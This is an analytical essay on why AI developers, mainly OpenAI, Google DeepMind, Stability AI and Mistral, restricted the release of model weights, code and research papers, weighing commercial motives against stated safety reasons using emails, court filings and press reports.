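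Safety concerns alone might still explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, but that explanation became weaker over time. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, an open language model that the London think tank Chatham House describes as comparable to GPT-3. After that, releasing GPT-3's weights would have given people seeking to misuse the model little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but OpenAI kept withholding them.

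### The Microsoft licence

By then OpenAI had another reason to keep GPT-3 closed. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" in its notice the same day and assured customers that the deal would not affect their access. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI would keep selling access through its own API. The exclusivity therefore presumably covered the right to take the model itself and build it into other products, since it can't have covered use of the model over the internet.

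Neither announcement included the contract, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had given up the right to publish GPT-3's weights. But an exclusive licence is worth very little if anyone can download the model for free, so from September 2020 OpenAI could hardly have released the weights without harming its largest investor.

OpenAI may have made this commitment even earlier. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a column for The Verge, quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's 2019 investment came with a licence to a single OpenAI model. If they are right and that model turned out to be GPT-3, OpenAI had promised to license its next big model while it was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. That would help explain why OpenAI never repeated GPT-2's staged release.

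### DALL-E 2 and a free competitor

OpenAI still released some of its work after GPT-3. When it announced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, it also open-sourced CLIP, a smaller model that matches pictures with text. But it kept the much better DALL-E 2 on its own servers and gave people access gradually. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), access went first to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to 1,000 new users a week from April 2022. In July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waiting list and charge $15 for 115 requests beyond a free monthly allowance.

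In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Chatham House, which dates the release to July, says the model could produce images similar to DALL-E's. People whose requests OpenAI's filters had blocked, or who were still waiting for an invitation, now had a free alternative.

OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, about five weeks later. By then, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI said it could open access because it had learned from real-world use how to build stronger filters against sexual and violent images and better ways of detecting misuse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) likewise attributed the slow rollout to safety concerns. OpenAI didn't mention Stable Diffusion in its announcement.

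The timing suggests that competition sped up OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI might have ended the waiting list that autumn anyway. It had been widening access since April and had invited the million users a month before Stable Diffusion came out. The waiting list also became less useful for safety once the people it kept out could use a free rival. OpenAI still didn't match Stability AI's release, because it opened its service but kept DALL-E 2's weights private.

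### "Before Stability or someone else does"

Musk's lawsuit produced much better evidence of how OpenAI reacted to Stability AI. On 1 October 2022, three days after the waiting list ended, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about what he called its "open source strategy". Willison (2026) reproduces an extract. Altman wanted to create and release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. "We'd like to do it soon, before Stability or someone else does," he wrote. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

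To illustrate Altman's reasoning, suppose a start-up asks investors for $50 million to train a GPT-3-class model and give it away, hoping to attract developers as Stable Diffusion had. If OpenAI has already released such a model, investors would probably refuse to fund another one, since people can already download OpenAI's for free. OpenAI would lose only the income from a model it was about to replace with GPT-4, which it had been preparing for launch since early August.

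In his email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed sharing a model in order to stop new competitors from getting started. People often assume that companies share their work out of principle and stop when they start to compete, but the choice to release or withhold a model doesn't by itself prove a company's motive. The email is strong evidence of Altman's motive because he was the chief executive telling his own board what he wanted to do and why.

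On a more charitable reading, Altman may have thought that fewer well-funded laboratories would mean less of a race and therefore safer AI. He could also have argued that BLOOM had already made GPT-3's abilities freely available, though BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was far too large for a home computer. But he makes neither argument in the extract. Two years earlier, OpenAI had defended its API by arguing that nobody can adjust access to an open model that turns out to be harmful, an objection that also applied to the model Altman was proposing.

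Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was at least as combative. In texts that Heath quotes, he worried that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the company's technology chief, agreed that it was missing an opportunity. She wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, set standards for them, and in the long run improve the company's chances of "maintaining lead, reducing competition".

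But Murati objected to the rush. She wrote that getting the model out within a couple of weeks "at any cost", because they had heard Stability was about to open-source a similar one, was "not in line at all with my motivations". She and Sutskever disagreed about speed and about how much weight to give a single rival, but both saw open release as a way to stay ahead. Neither mentions misuse in the lines Heath quotes. Heath dates the texts only to 2022, so they may have come before or after Altman's email, though they seem to concern the same plan.

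OpenAI never released the model. According to the International AI Safety Report, the language models OpenAI released in August 2025 were its first downloadable ones since 2019. The published documents don't explain why OpenAI dropped the idea. It may have failed to make a model that was both good enough and small enough, Murati's objection may have prevailed, or the company may have lost interest after ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, became hugely popular.

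In the same year that it considered openness as a tactic, OpenAI withdrew a formal commitment to it. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation had said that it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial, Altman said that OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 to remove the open-source mission.

### What Microsoft paid for

When Altman wrote to the board, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for another $10 billion. The filing by Musk's lawyers, as quoted by Heath, gives the terms of three investments.

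| Agreement | Amount | Limit on Microsoft's return | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times the investment | A licence to one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | Commercial use of any model developed during the agreement, except AGI |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first, rising by 20% a year | Everything developed before or during the agreement, except AGI |

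The lawyers' figure for 2019 is well below the 100-times limit reported by the Fletcher School. The lawyers say OpenAI left the 2019 figure out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request. Neither company announced the 2021 investment.

According to the same filing, Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company invested only half, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". In 2022, the lawyers say, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed to bring in $100 million of revenue to secure the $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged Altman to release a paid version. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits and the non-profit 2% until the outside investors had received their returns.

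Musk's lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for money, so they had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging material. Their account of who was "prodding" whom is argument, but the amounts and the phrases they quote from internal documents are harder to dispute. The three investments they list add up to $13 billion, which matches the total that Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* gives for the whole period, although that figure also comes from one of Musk's lawyers.

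OpenAI needed money. *The Openness of AI*, a 2023 report by Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues for the investment firm Contrary, cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022, while it was projecting only $200 million of revenue for 2023. Its spending on cloud computing had grown from $7.9 million in 2017 to a combined $120 million in 2019 and 2020. A company in this position, with a revenue target to meet before its next investment, would have found it awkward to give away a model as good as one it was selling, which may be another reason why the 2022 plan was not carried out.

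The terms that Heath quotes show that Microsoft wanted products and had bought broad rights to the technology behind them. None of these terms forbids OpenAI to publish weights or methods, or shows that Microsoft asked for secrecy, and OpenAI may have chosen secrecy without being asked.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and sold access to it from the start. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is about a hundred pages long but, unlike the GPT-3 paper, contains almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model.

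| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 175 billion | Not given |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with their dimensions | "Transformer-style", the same general type as earlier GPT models |
| Training data | Five collections, with sizes and proportions | Public and licensed data, with no list |
| Hardware and computing | Nvidia V100 chips at Microsoft, total computing used | Not given |
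| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate and others | Not given |
| Performance | Dozens of language tests | Language tests and professional exams |

OpenAI was more forthcoming about safety. An attached "system card" describes what outside testers found when they tried to misuse GPT-4 and how OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also released Evals, its software for testing models. This fits the exception for safety work in OpenAI's Charter.

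OpenAI said it left out the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told several reporters that week that competition mattered more. An hour after the announcement, he told MIT Technology Review, "It's pretty competitive out there". The magazine's article *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why* (2023) called GPT-4 the company's most secretive release yet. Kahn (2023) reports in Fortune that Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily meant to stop rivals from quickly copying the model. Sutskever also said safety would become a reason to limit such information as models grew more capable.

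Sutskever also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). His statement is unusually convincing because naming safety as the main reason would have made OpenAI look better.

### "Flat out, we were wrong"

Vincent also asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed how it shared research. "We were wrong," he replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He said it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that within a few years this would be obvious to everyone. OpenAI had already written in February, as Chatham House notes, that it had been wrong in its "original thinking about openness" and now wanted to "safely share access".

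Sutskever's 2023 admission doesn't fit well with his private email of January 2016, in which he already expected OpenAI to become less open as AI advanced. His concern about the dangers of openness was therefore not new in 2023.

Sutskever's remarks to The Verge also fit poorly with 2022 texts in which he complained that OpenAI wasn't doing enough with open source to hurt a competitor. He could have believed that a GPT-3-level model was safe to give away but that later ones wouldn't be, and his remarks were mostly about the future. But readers of the interview would not have guessed that he had recently wanted OpenAI to take open source more seriously.

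### Can safety explain hiding the size of a model?

Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help anyone use the model to write spam, break into a computer or make a weapon, so concern about misuse alone does not explain why OpenAI withheld the number.

Withholding the list of training data is no easier to justify in this way. Vincent asked whether OpenAI was hiding it for fear of copyright lawsuits, at a time when artists and the picture agency Getty Images were suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material. Legal risk may therefore have been a motive for this omission, alongside competition.

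Secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face whom Harrison and colleagues quote, said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh secrecy against the scientific value of disclosure.

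Without official figures, outsiders guessed at the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) extrapolates from a graph in OpenAI's report to estimate that the model had about 17 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. Training a model that size would have taken about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), twenty times the largest dataset anyone had reported. The estimate depends on several assumptions about how performance improves with size, which nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could check.

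The best safety argument for hiding GPT-4's size is that disclosure would intensify the race between AI developers, which follows Bostrom's reasoning about a shrinking lead. Rivals who know the model's size, computing requirements and training data know what to buy and which experiments they can skip. OpenAI took this problem seriously and, in the GPT-4 system card, defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that competition will lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner.

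A wish to avoid speeding up the AI race could explain OpenAI's secrecy, but so could a wish to protect its market, since both are reasons to withhold its methods. The two motives can be told apart only where slowing the race would have gone against OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and showed that it could predict some of the model's abilities from far smaller training runs. Customers and regulators had good reasons to want the test results, but both disclosures also gave rivals evidence that building larger models was still worthwhile.

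OpenAI asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the GPT-4 launch would affect acceleration risk. They predicted that a quieter publicity campaign would reduce the risk, as would waiting another six months. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of this risk, and a purely commercial company might have launched sooner. But OpenAI didn't wait the additional six months. Waiting would have cost it half a year of income from its best model, whereas it lost no sales by keeping GPT-4's size secret.

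## Google and DeepMind's limits on research papers and code, 2022–2026

Google published some of its most valuable ideas long before it sold a chatbot. In 2004 Jeff Dean and another Google engineer presented a paper explaining how the company split enormous computing jobs across thousands of machines, which would have been useful to rival search companies. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design that now underlies almost every large language model. A transformer calculates how much each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of the others. During training it can process all the words at once, so it learns quickly from huge amounts of text. OpenAI used the design for its GPT models, and the T stands for "transformer".

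Google also used transformers and learned from outsiders' discoveries about them, but OpenAI was the first to turn one into a hugely popular chatbot. Over the next few years, Google limited what its researchers could publish. The limits eventually covered DeepMind too, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in April 2023.

### Papers without models

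In May and June 2022 Google published papers on two image generators, Imagen and Parti, but didn't release the models or their code. Its researchers worried that people would misuse the models, and that the models had picked up harmful stereotypes from pictures on the web. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave a similar reason in an interview that November, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that Google didn't want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls".

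Google published the papers but withheld the models, which, as with GPT-3, fits a fear of misuse better than a fear of competitors. But Google also had a commercial reason to be cautious with chatbots, because their direct answers could draw people away from search results and the advertisements beside them.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified about this period in October 2023, during the US Department of Justice's lawsuit accusing Google of monopolizing search. He said Google had gradually developed its AI while "keeping it behind the covers," according to Fortune (2023). The department's lawyers argued that this hesitation gave way to an internal "code red" once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT into the Bing search engine became public. The lawyers had an interest in showing that Google moved only when a competitor forced it to. But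 a rival's product did prompt the change, and nobody pointed to a new finding that Google's models were safer than it had thought. Google's safety concern could still have been sincere, because a second chatbot added less danger than the first once millions of people were using ChatGPT.

### Products first, papers afterwards

In February 2023 Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which reproduces the opening of a Washington Post report, says he had run his department like a university and that it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats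 up*. The Post, citing people familiar with the meeting where Dean announced the change, also reported that Google adopted the rule partly because it feared its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

Competition explains this rule better than safety does, because the rule depends on whether Google has used the research yet. If a Google researcher found a way to run a chatbot at half the cost, the finding would be of little use to a criminal, but Google would still hold it back until its own chatbot used it. If another researcher found a way to make fake photographs more convincing, putting the technique into a Google product wouldn't make the paper any safer to publish.

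Bostrom's safety argument for keeping methods secret is that publishing them speeds up a race between developers. In 2022 Google published its methods and held back its models. It held back its methods in 2023, but Fox Business reports that it was also speeding up its product launches. A laboratory trying to slow the race would have had no reason to hurry its models to the public. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 a month after Dean's announcement, and Sutskever also gave competition as the main reason.

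### What DeepMind's scientists told the Financial Times

At the start of April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Its sources were seven unnamed current and former DeepMind research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main claims. According to the report, DeepMind had introduced a tougher vetting process, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people with knowledge of the matter said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit, or that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

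One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former researcher said that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out". Some papers never came out, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

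DeepMind replied it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. This reply is consistent with nearly everything the scientists described, including the embargo.

All of these articles retell the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another. But the report drew on seven sources, a large number for a story about internal rules. Some of them still worked at DeepMind and were taking a risk by talking. Dean's instruction two years earlier also makes their account easier to believe.

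A laboratory can have a good reason to delay a paper about a flaw. Under responsible disclosure, a common practice in computer security, researchers privately tell the affected company and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. A short news summary, *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*, mentions that DeepMind has a policy of this kind for security findings. The policy could explain some of what the scientists described.

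| Reported practice | As a way to stay ahead of rivals | As responsible disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month embargo on strategic papers | Fits well, because rivals learn of each idea half a year late | Fits badly, because most such papers reveal no flaw to repair |
| Approval from several members of staff | Fits | Fits |
| Blocking papers that embarrass Gemini | Fits, because it protects the product's reputation | Fits only if attackers could exploit the weakness, and only until Google repairs it |
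| Blocking papers on flaws in OpenAI's models | Fits badly, because publishing would hurt a rival | Fits while OpenAI is making repairs, but doesn't justify a permanent block |

The embargo is the best-supported detail, and competition explains it much better. The blocked research on OpenAI is harder to interpret. DeepMind published similar work in late 2023, when its researchers and colleagues at five universities showed that they could make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, including people's personal information. 404 Media covered the paper, and the researchers had told OpenAI about the problem before publishing. DeepMind may have become stricter after that, or it may have wanted to avoid trading public attacks with a competitor that could just as easily look for flaws in Gemini.

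A six-month embargo matters in a field where companies release new models several times a year, but the paper is eventually published. Permanently blocking unflattering results does more damage to science, because the published papers will make Gemini look better than the full set of results would. This would mislead customers choosing between models, and also safety researchers if the missing papers showed that Gemini was easier to misuse.

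Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up selling AI tools to scientists, called the new rules "the end of an era of openness and collaboration". In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she cited DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold as an example of a project the company would no longer release so readily. DeepMind had already restricted the latest version of AlphaFold a year earlier.

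### AlphaFold 3 appears without its code

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its genetic sequence. DeepMind released the code in 2021 and also published a free database of 200 million predicted structures. Other scientists adapted the code for purposes such as designing new proteins. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins and include many drugs. Kahn (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that, in the companies' own tests, AlphaFold 3 accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software.

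This made the new version much more useful for finding drugs, which is Isomorphic's business. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 internally and had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

The *Nature* paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run. DeepMind also opened a free website where scientists could request ten predictions a day for non-commercial research. They had to choose ligands from a fixed list, so they couldn't test a new drug candidate. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, told *Nature*'s reporters that the company wanted to help scientists while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Companies rarely give a commercial reason for secrecy so openly. The restrictions fit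 that reason, because testing new drug candidates is the feature Isomorphic's competitors would have wanted most.

### The scientists' letter and the journal's defence

Within days, ten scientists had written a letter of protest to *Nature*. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but objected to claiming the prestige of a scientific paper for results that nobody could reproduce. Other scientists couldn't check the claims about new drug-like molecules, because the website didn't accept them and turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

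One of its authors, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and asked for the code several times but never received it. He told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that he had warned the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and that *Nature* then gave him no chance to review the revised version.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal allows exceptions to its rules on sharing code. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, she said the editors weigh many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and that pseudocode can help others reproduce the work. In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* added that private companies fund most of the world's research and don't publish most of it in journals, so working with them to get more of it reviewed was worthwhile.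 This is a reasonable argument for publishing the paper, since a partial description is more useful than none, but a weaker one for calling it peer-reviewed in the usual sense, because the reviewer who asked for the code could not test it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, complained of a double standard, since *Nature* expects university scientists to supply their code.

DeepMind gave in while the letter was still collecting signatures. Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's chief AI officer, said they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They released it on 11 November 2024, according to a note added to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. An *Addendum* to the *Nature* paper later that month recorded the release of code that can run the model but isn't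 enough to train a new one.

| | May 2024 | November 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Pseudocode only | Code for running the model, for non-commercial use | The same kind of code, under a licence that allows commercial use |
| Weights | Withheld | On request, for non-commercial organizations | No change |
| Website | 10 predictions a day, fixed list of ligands | 20 a day | Still non-commercial, with a limited list of ligands |

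*AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, a 2025 paper by Elofsson, records that the code originally had a non-commercial licence. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaFold 3*, now lists a standard open-source licence. A drug company can download the code but still can't use DeepMind's weights. Google's request form for the weights, also titled *AlphaFold 3*, limits them to bodies such as universities, charities and governments. Google decides each request at its "sole discretion" and puts a unique identifier in every copy. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organization, use them on behalf of a company, or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

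The timing suggests that the protest had an effect. DeepMind may already have intended to release the code, but it hadn't promised to do so when the paper came out. The concession the scientists won was the one least harmful to Isomorphic's business, because university laboratories doing basic research don't compete with it. DeepMind kept the restriction on companies, and Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* contain a similar restriction for a later model that analyses DNA.

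The restriction hasn't stopped drug companies from using the technology. AlQuraishi's group started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode soon after the paper appeared. Drug companies began using the resulting model, OpenFold3, before its official release, and five of them agreed to train it further on their private data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. DeepMind gave Isomorphic a head start of perhaps a year and a half by publishing a detailed method but withholding the weights.

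### Did DeepMind ever give biosecurity as its reason?

Skipper's mention of biosecurity gave the impression that DeepMind had withheld the code to prevent people from using AlphaFold 3 to design a toxin or a virus. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who works on computational protein design, disputed this in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024). Johnson found no statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was a reason for limiting access. The closest was a line in the launch announcement about consulting more than 50 experts on the models' capabilities and risks.

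John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, told Kahn that DeepMind had concluded from those consultations that the benefits to science far outweighed any extra risk of AlphaFold 3 helping someone make a bioweapon. Jumper was speaking at the launch of a restricted website, so he may have meant only that the website was safe enough. If he meant the model in general, DeepMind had little safety reason to withhold the code.

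Johnson's best evidence is DeepMind's release of AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, in September 2023. DeepMind published the code but withheld other parts of the model, saying this was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". So DeepMind was willing to cite safety when that was its reason, and it knew how to let scientists check its work without giving them a finished tool. With AlphaFold 3, it withheld the code as well, and its head of AI for science talked about Isomorphic.

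The rules for the weights are further evidence of a commercial motive. Checking who requests them and putting an identifier in each copy could help keep them from terrorists. But the ban on commercial use excludes Pfizer and the rest of the drug industry, and the ban on training similar models protects DeepMind from imitators. Biosecurity may have made DeepMind more comfortable with restricting access, but the commercial motive explains much more of what it did.

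### Open Gemma, closed Gemini

In February 2024, Google became more open in one respect by releasing Gemma, a family of small language models built with some of the same research and technology as Gemini. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, while Gemini is available only through Google's products and paid API.

Google can give away Gemma and still charge for Gemini because the two serve different customers. A developer who wants a model to run on a phone or a private computer can't use Gemini's large versions, so Google loses few sales by offering Gemma for free. If Google didn't offer a free model of this size, the developer would use another company's. A developer who needs the most capable model still has to pay for Gemini, and some who start with Gemma will later pay for Gemini or Google's cloud computers.

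Safety concerns would lead to the same decision, because a small model is less dangerous and others like it are already available. Gemma's release therefore doesn't show which motive matters more to Google, but it does show that a company can relax its policy on weights while tightening its policy on papers. Gemma came out a year after Dean told his staff to hold back their research and a year before the Financial Times reported the six-month embargo. The weights of a small model reveal much less about the methods behind next year's Gemini than a paper by a DeepMind researcher might.

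### Did the rules drive researchers away?

In 2016, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should share its work partly "for recruitment purposes". If openness does attract researchers, DeepMind's secrecy should have made it harder to hire and keep them.

Data from August 2026 are consistent with this. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. It made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% three years later.

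Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind lost ground in areas including language models, but gained ground in machine learning for science. Of those who left in the past year, 19.2% specialised in language models or models that combine text and images, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the rules were driving people away, because the six-month embargo applied to generative AI.

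But rivals were also offering the most money to people who build language models, so pay would produce the same pattern. Current and former staff told Nolan about aggressive poaching, low morale, frustration at falling behind, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's earlier article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), describes 60-hour weeks and anger over a contract with the Pentagon but doesn't mention publication rules.

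Zeki's comparison is of limited help because it starts in the second quarter of 2023, after Dean had told Google's researchers to hold back their papers, and so includes no figure from before that instruction. The ratio would also have fallen if DeepMind had hired fewer people as it grew.

Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights and most of the training details of their best models secret, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish such work would gain little by moving to either. One former DeepMind engineer complained to Nolan that people who "thought they were joining an AI research lab" had to build products for Google instead. The publication rules were part of this shift from research to products, and probably made some people more willing to accept an offer. It is not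 known how many would have stayed under looser rules.

### After the change of leadership

In early August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a company. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its "research autonomy", which could mean freedom to choose what to study but no more freedom to publish it. No new publication rules have been reported since.

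DeepMind has continued to publish in areas where publishing does little to help Gemini's competitors. On 8 September, Fortune reported that DeepMind had released predictions of the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. A week later, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The first essays on the institute's website include one on economic policy and one by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who argue that developers should keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can watch for deception.

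## Stability AI, Mistral, xAI and Alibaba: open early models, closed best models

Google already had customers and a research reputation when it began holding back papers. A company that enters the market late has neither, and giving away a good model is a quick way to get noticed. This suggests that newcomers give away weights to win users, then restrict their models when they need revenue. If so, they should restrict their best models first. Mistral in early 2024 comes closest to this pattern, while Alibaba ended up doing nearly the reverse.

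### Stability AI tries to charge

Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*, a chapter of an online history of AI, recounts that Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque raised money at a billion-dollar valuation by promoting open release, but that the company never built a lasting business on Stable Diffusion's free weights. Getty Images and a group of artists were also suing the company over copyright. Mostaque resigned in March 2024.

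On 12 June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Anyone could download the weights, but commercial users had to pay. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024), a "creator" licence started at $20 a month. It was available only to companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in outside investment and fewer than a million monthly users. Larger companies needed an enterprise licence.

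The model often mangled human bodies and users openly mocked it, which made it a bad time to ask for money. In its *License Update*, Stability AI admitted that the model had disappointed people and that its licence had "caused some confusion and concern". New terms dated 5 July made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. The company also promised never to make users who followed the licence delete their images or fine-tuned models, "even if you never pay".

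Under the new terms, Stability AI stopped charging its smallest customers but still charged larger ones. A two-person studio earning $300,000 a year, which had owed at least $240 a year, now owed nothing. A start-up with $2 million from investors and no sales gained more, because it had been too big for the creator licence in June and owed nothing in July. A company with $5 million of revenue still had to pay.

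Stability AI had little power to demand more from its users. They could keep running the older Stable Diffusion models, which the company couldn't take back. It also couldn't see who was using the new model, which *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* advertised as small enough for consumer PCs and laptops. Under the revised terms, the company asked small businesses to report themselves by filling in a form.

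In October 2024 Stability AI released three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The European Open Source AI Index lists the largest, Large, under the same licence with the $1 million limit. Consistent with the pattern, Stability AI restricted its models when it needed revenue, but it charged for them rather than withholding the weights, and its users forced it to partly back down within a month. It explained the licence entirely in terms of customers, creators and small businesses, and didn't present the fees as a safety measure.

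### Mistral closes its largest model, then opens a later one

Mistral released a closed model five months after its first free one. Three researchers founded the company in Paris in the spring of 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind, while Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample had worked at Meta on its first Llama model. Investors put in €105 million that June, before Mistral had released anything.

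On 27 September Mistral published the weights of a small model, Mistral 7B, by posting a file-sharing link on X. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. In December it released the larger Mixtral 8x7B in the same way and raised another $415 million at a valuation of about $2 billion. Neuron Makers point out that Mistral was offering openness to investors as well as developers.

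In February 2024 Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, only through an API. It also signed a distribution deal with Microsoft worth around €15 million. The deal drew the attention of EU competition authorities, and critics accused Mistral of quietly abandoning open models.

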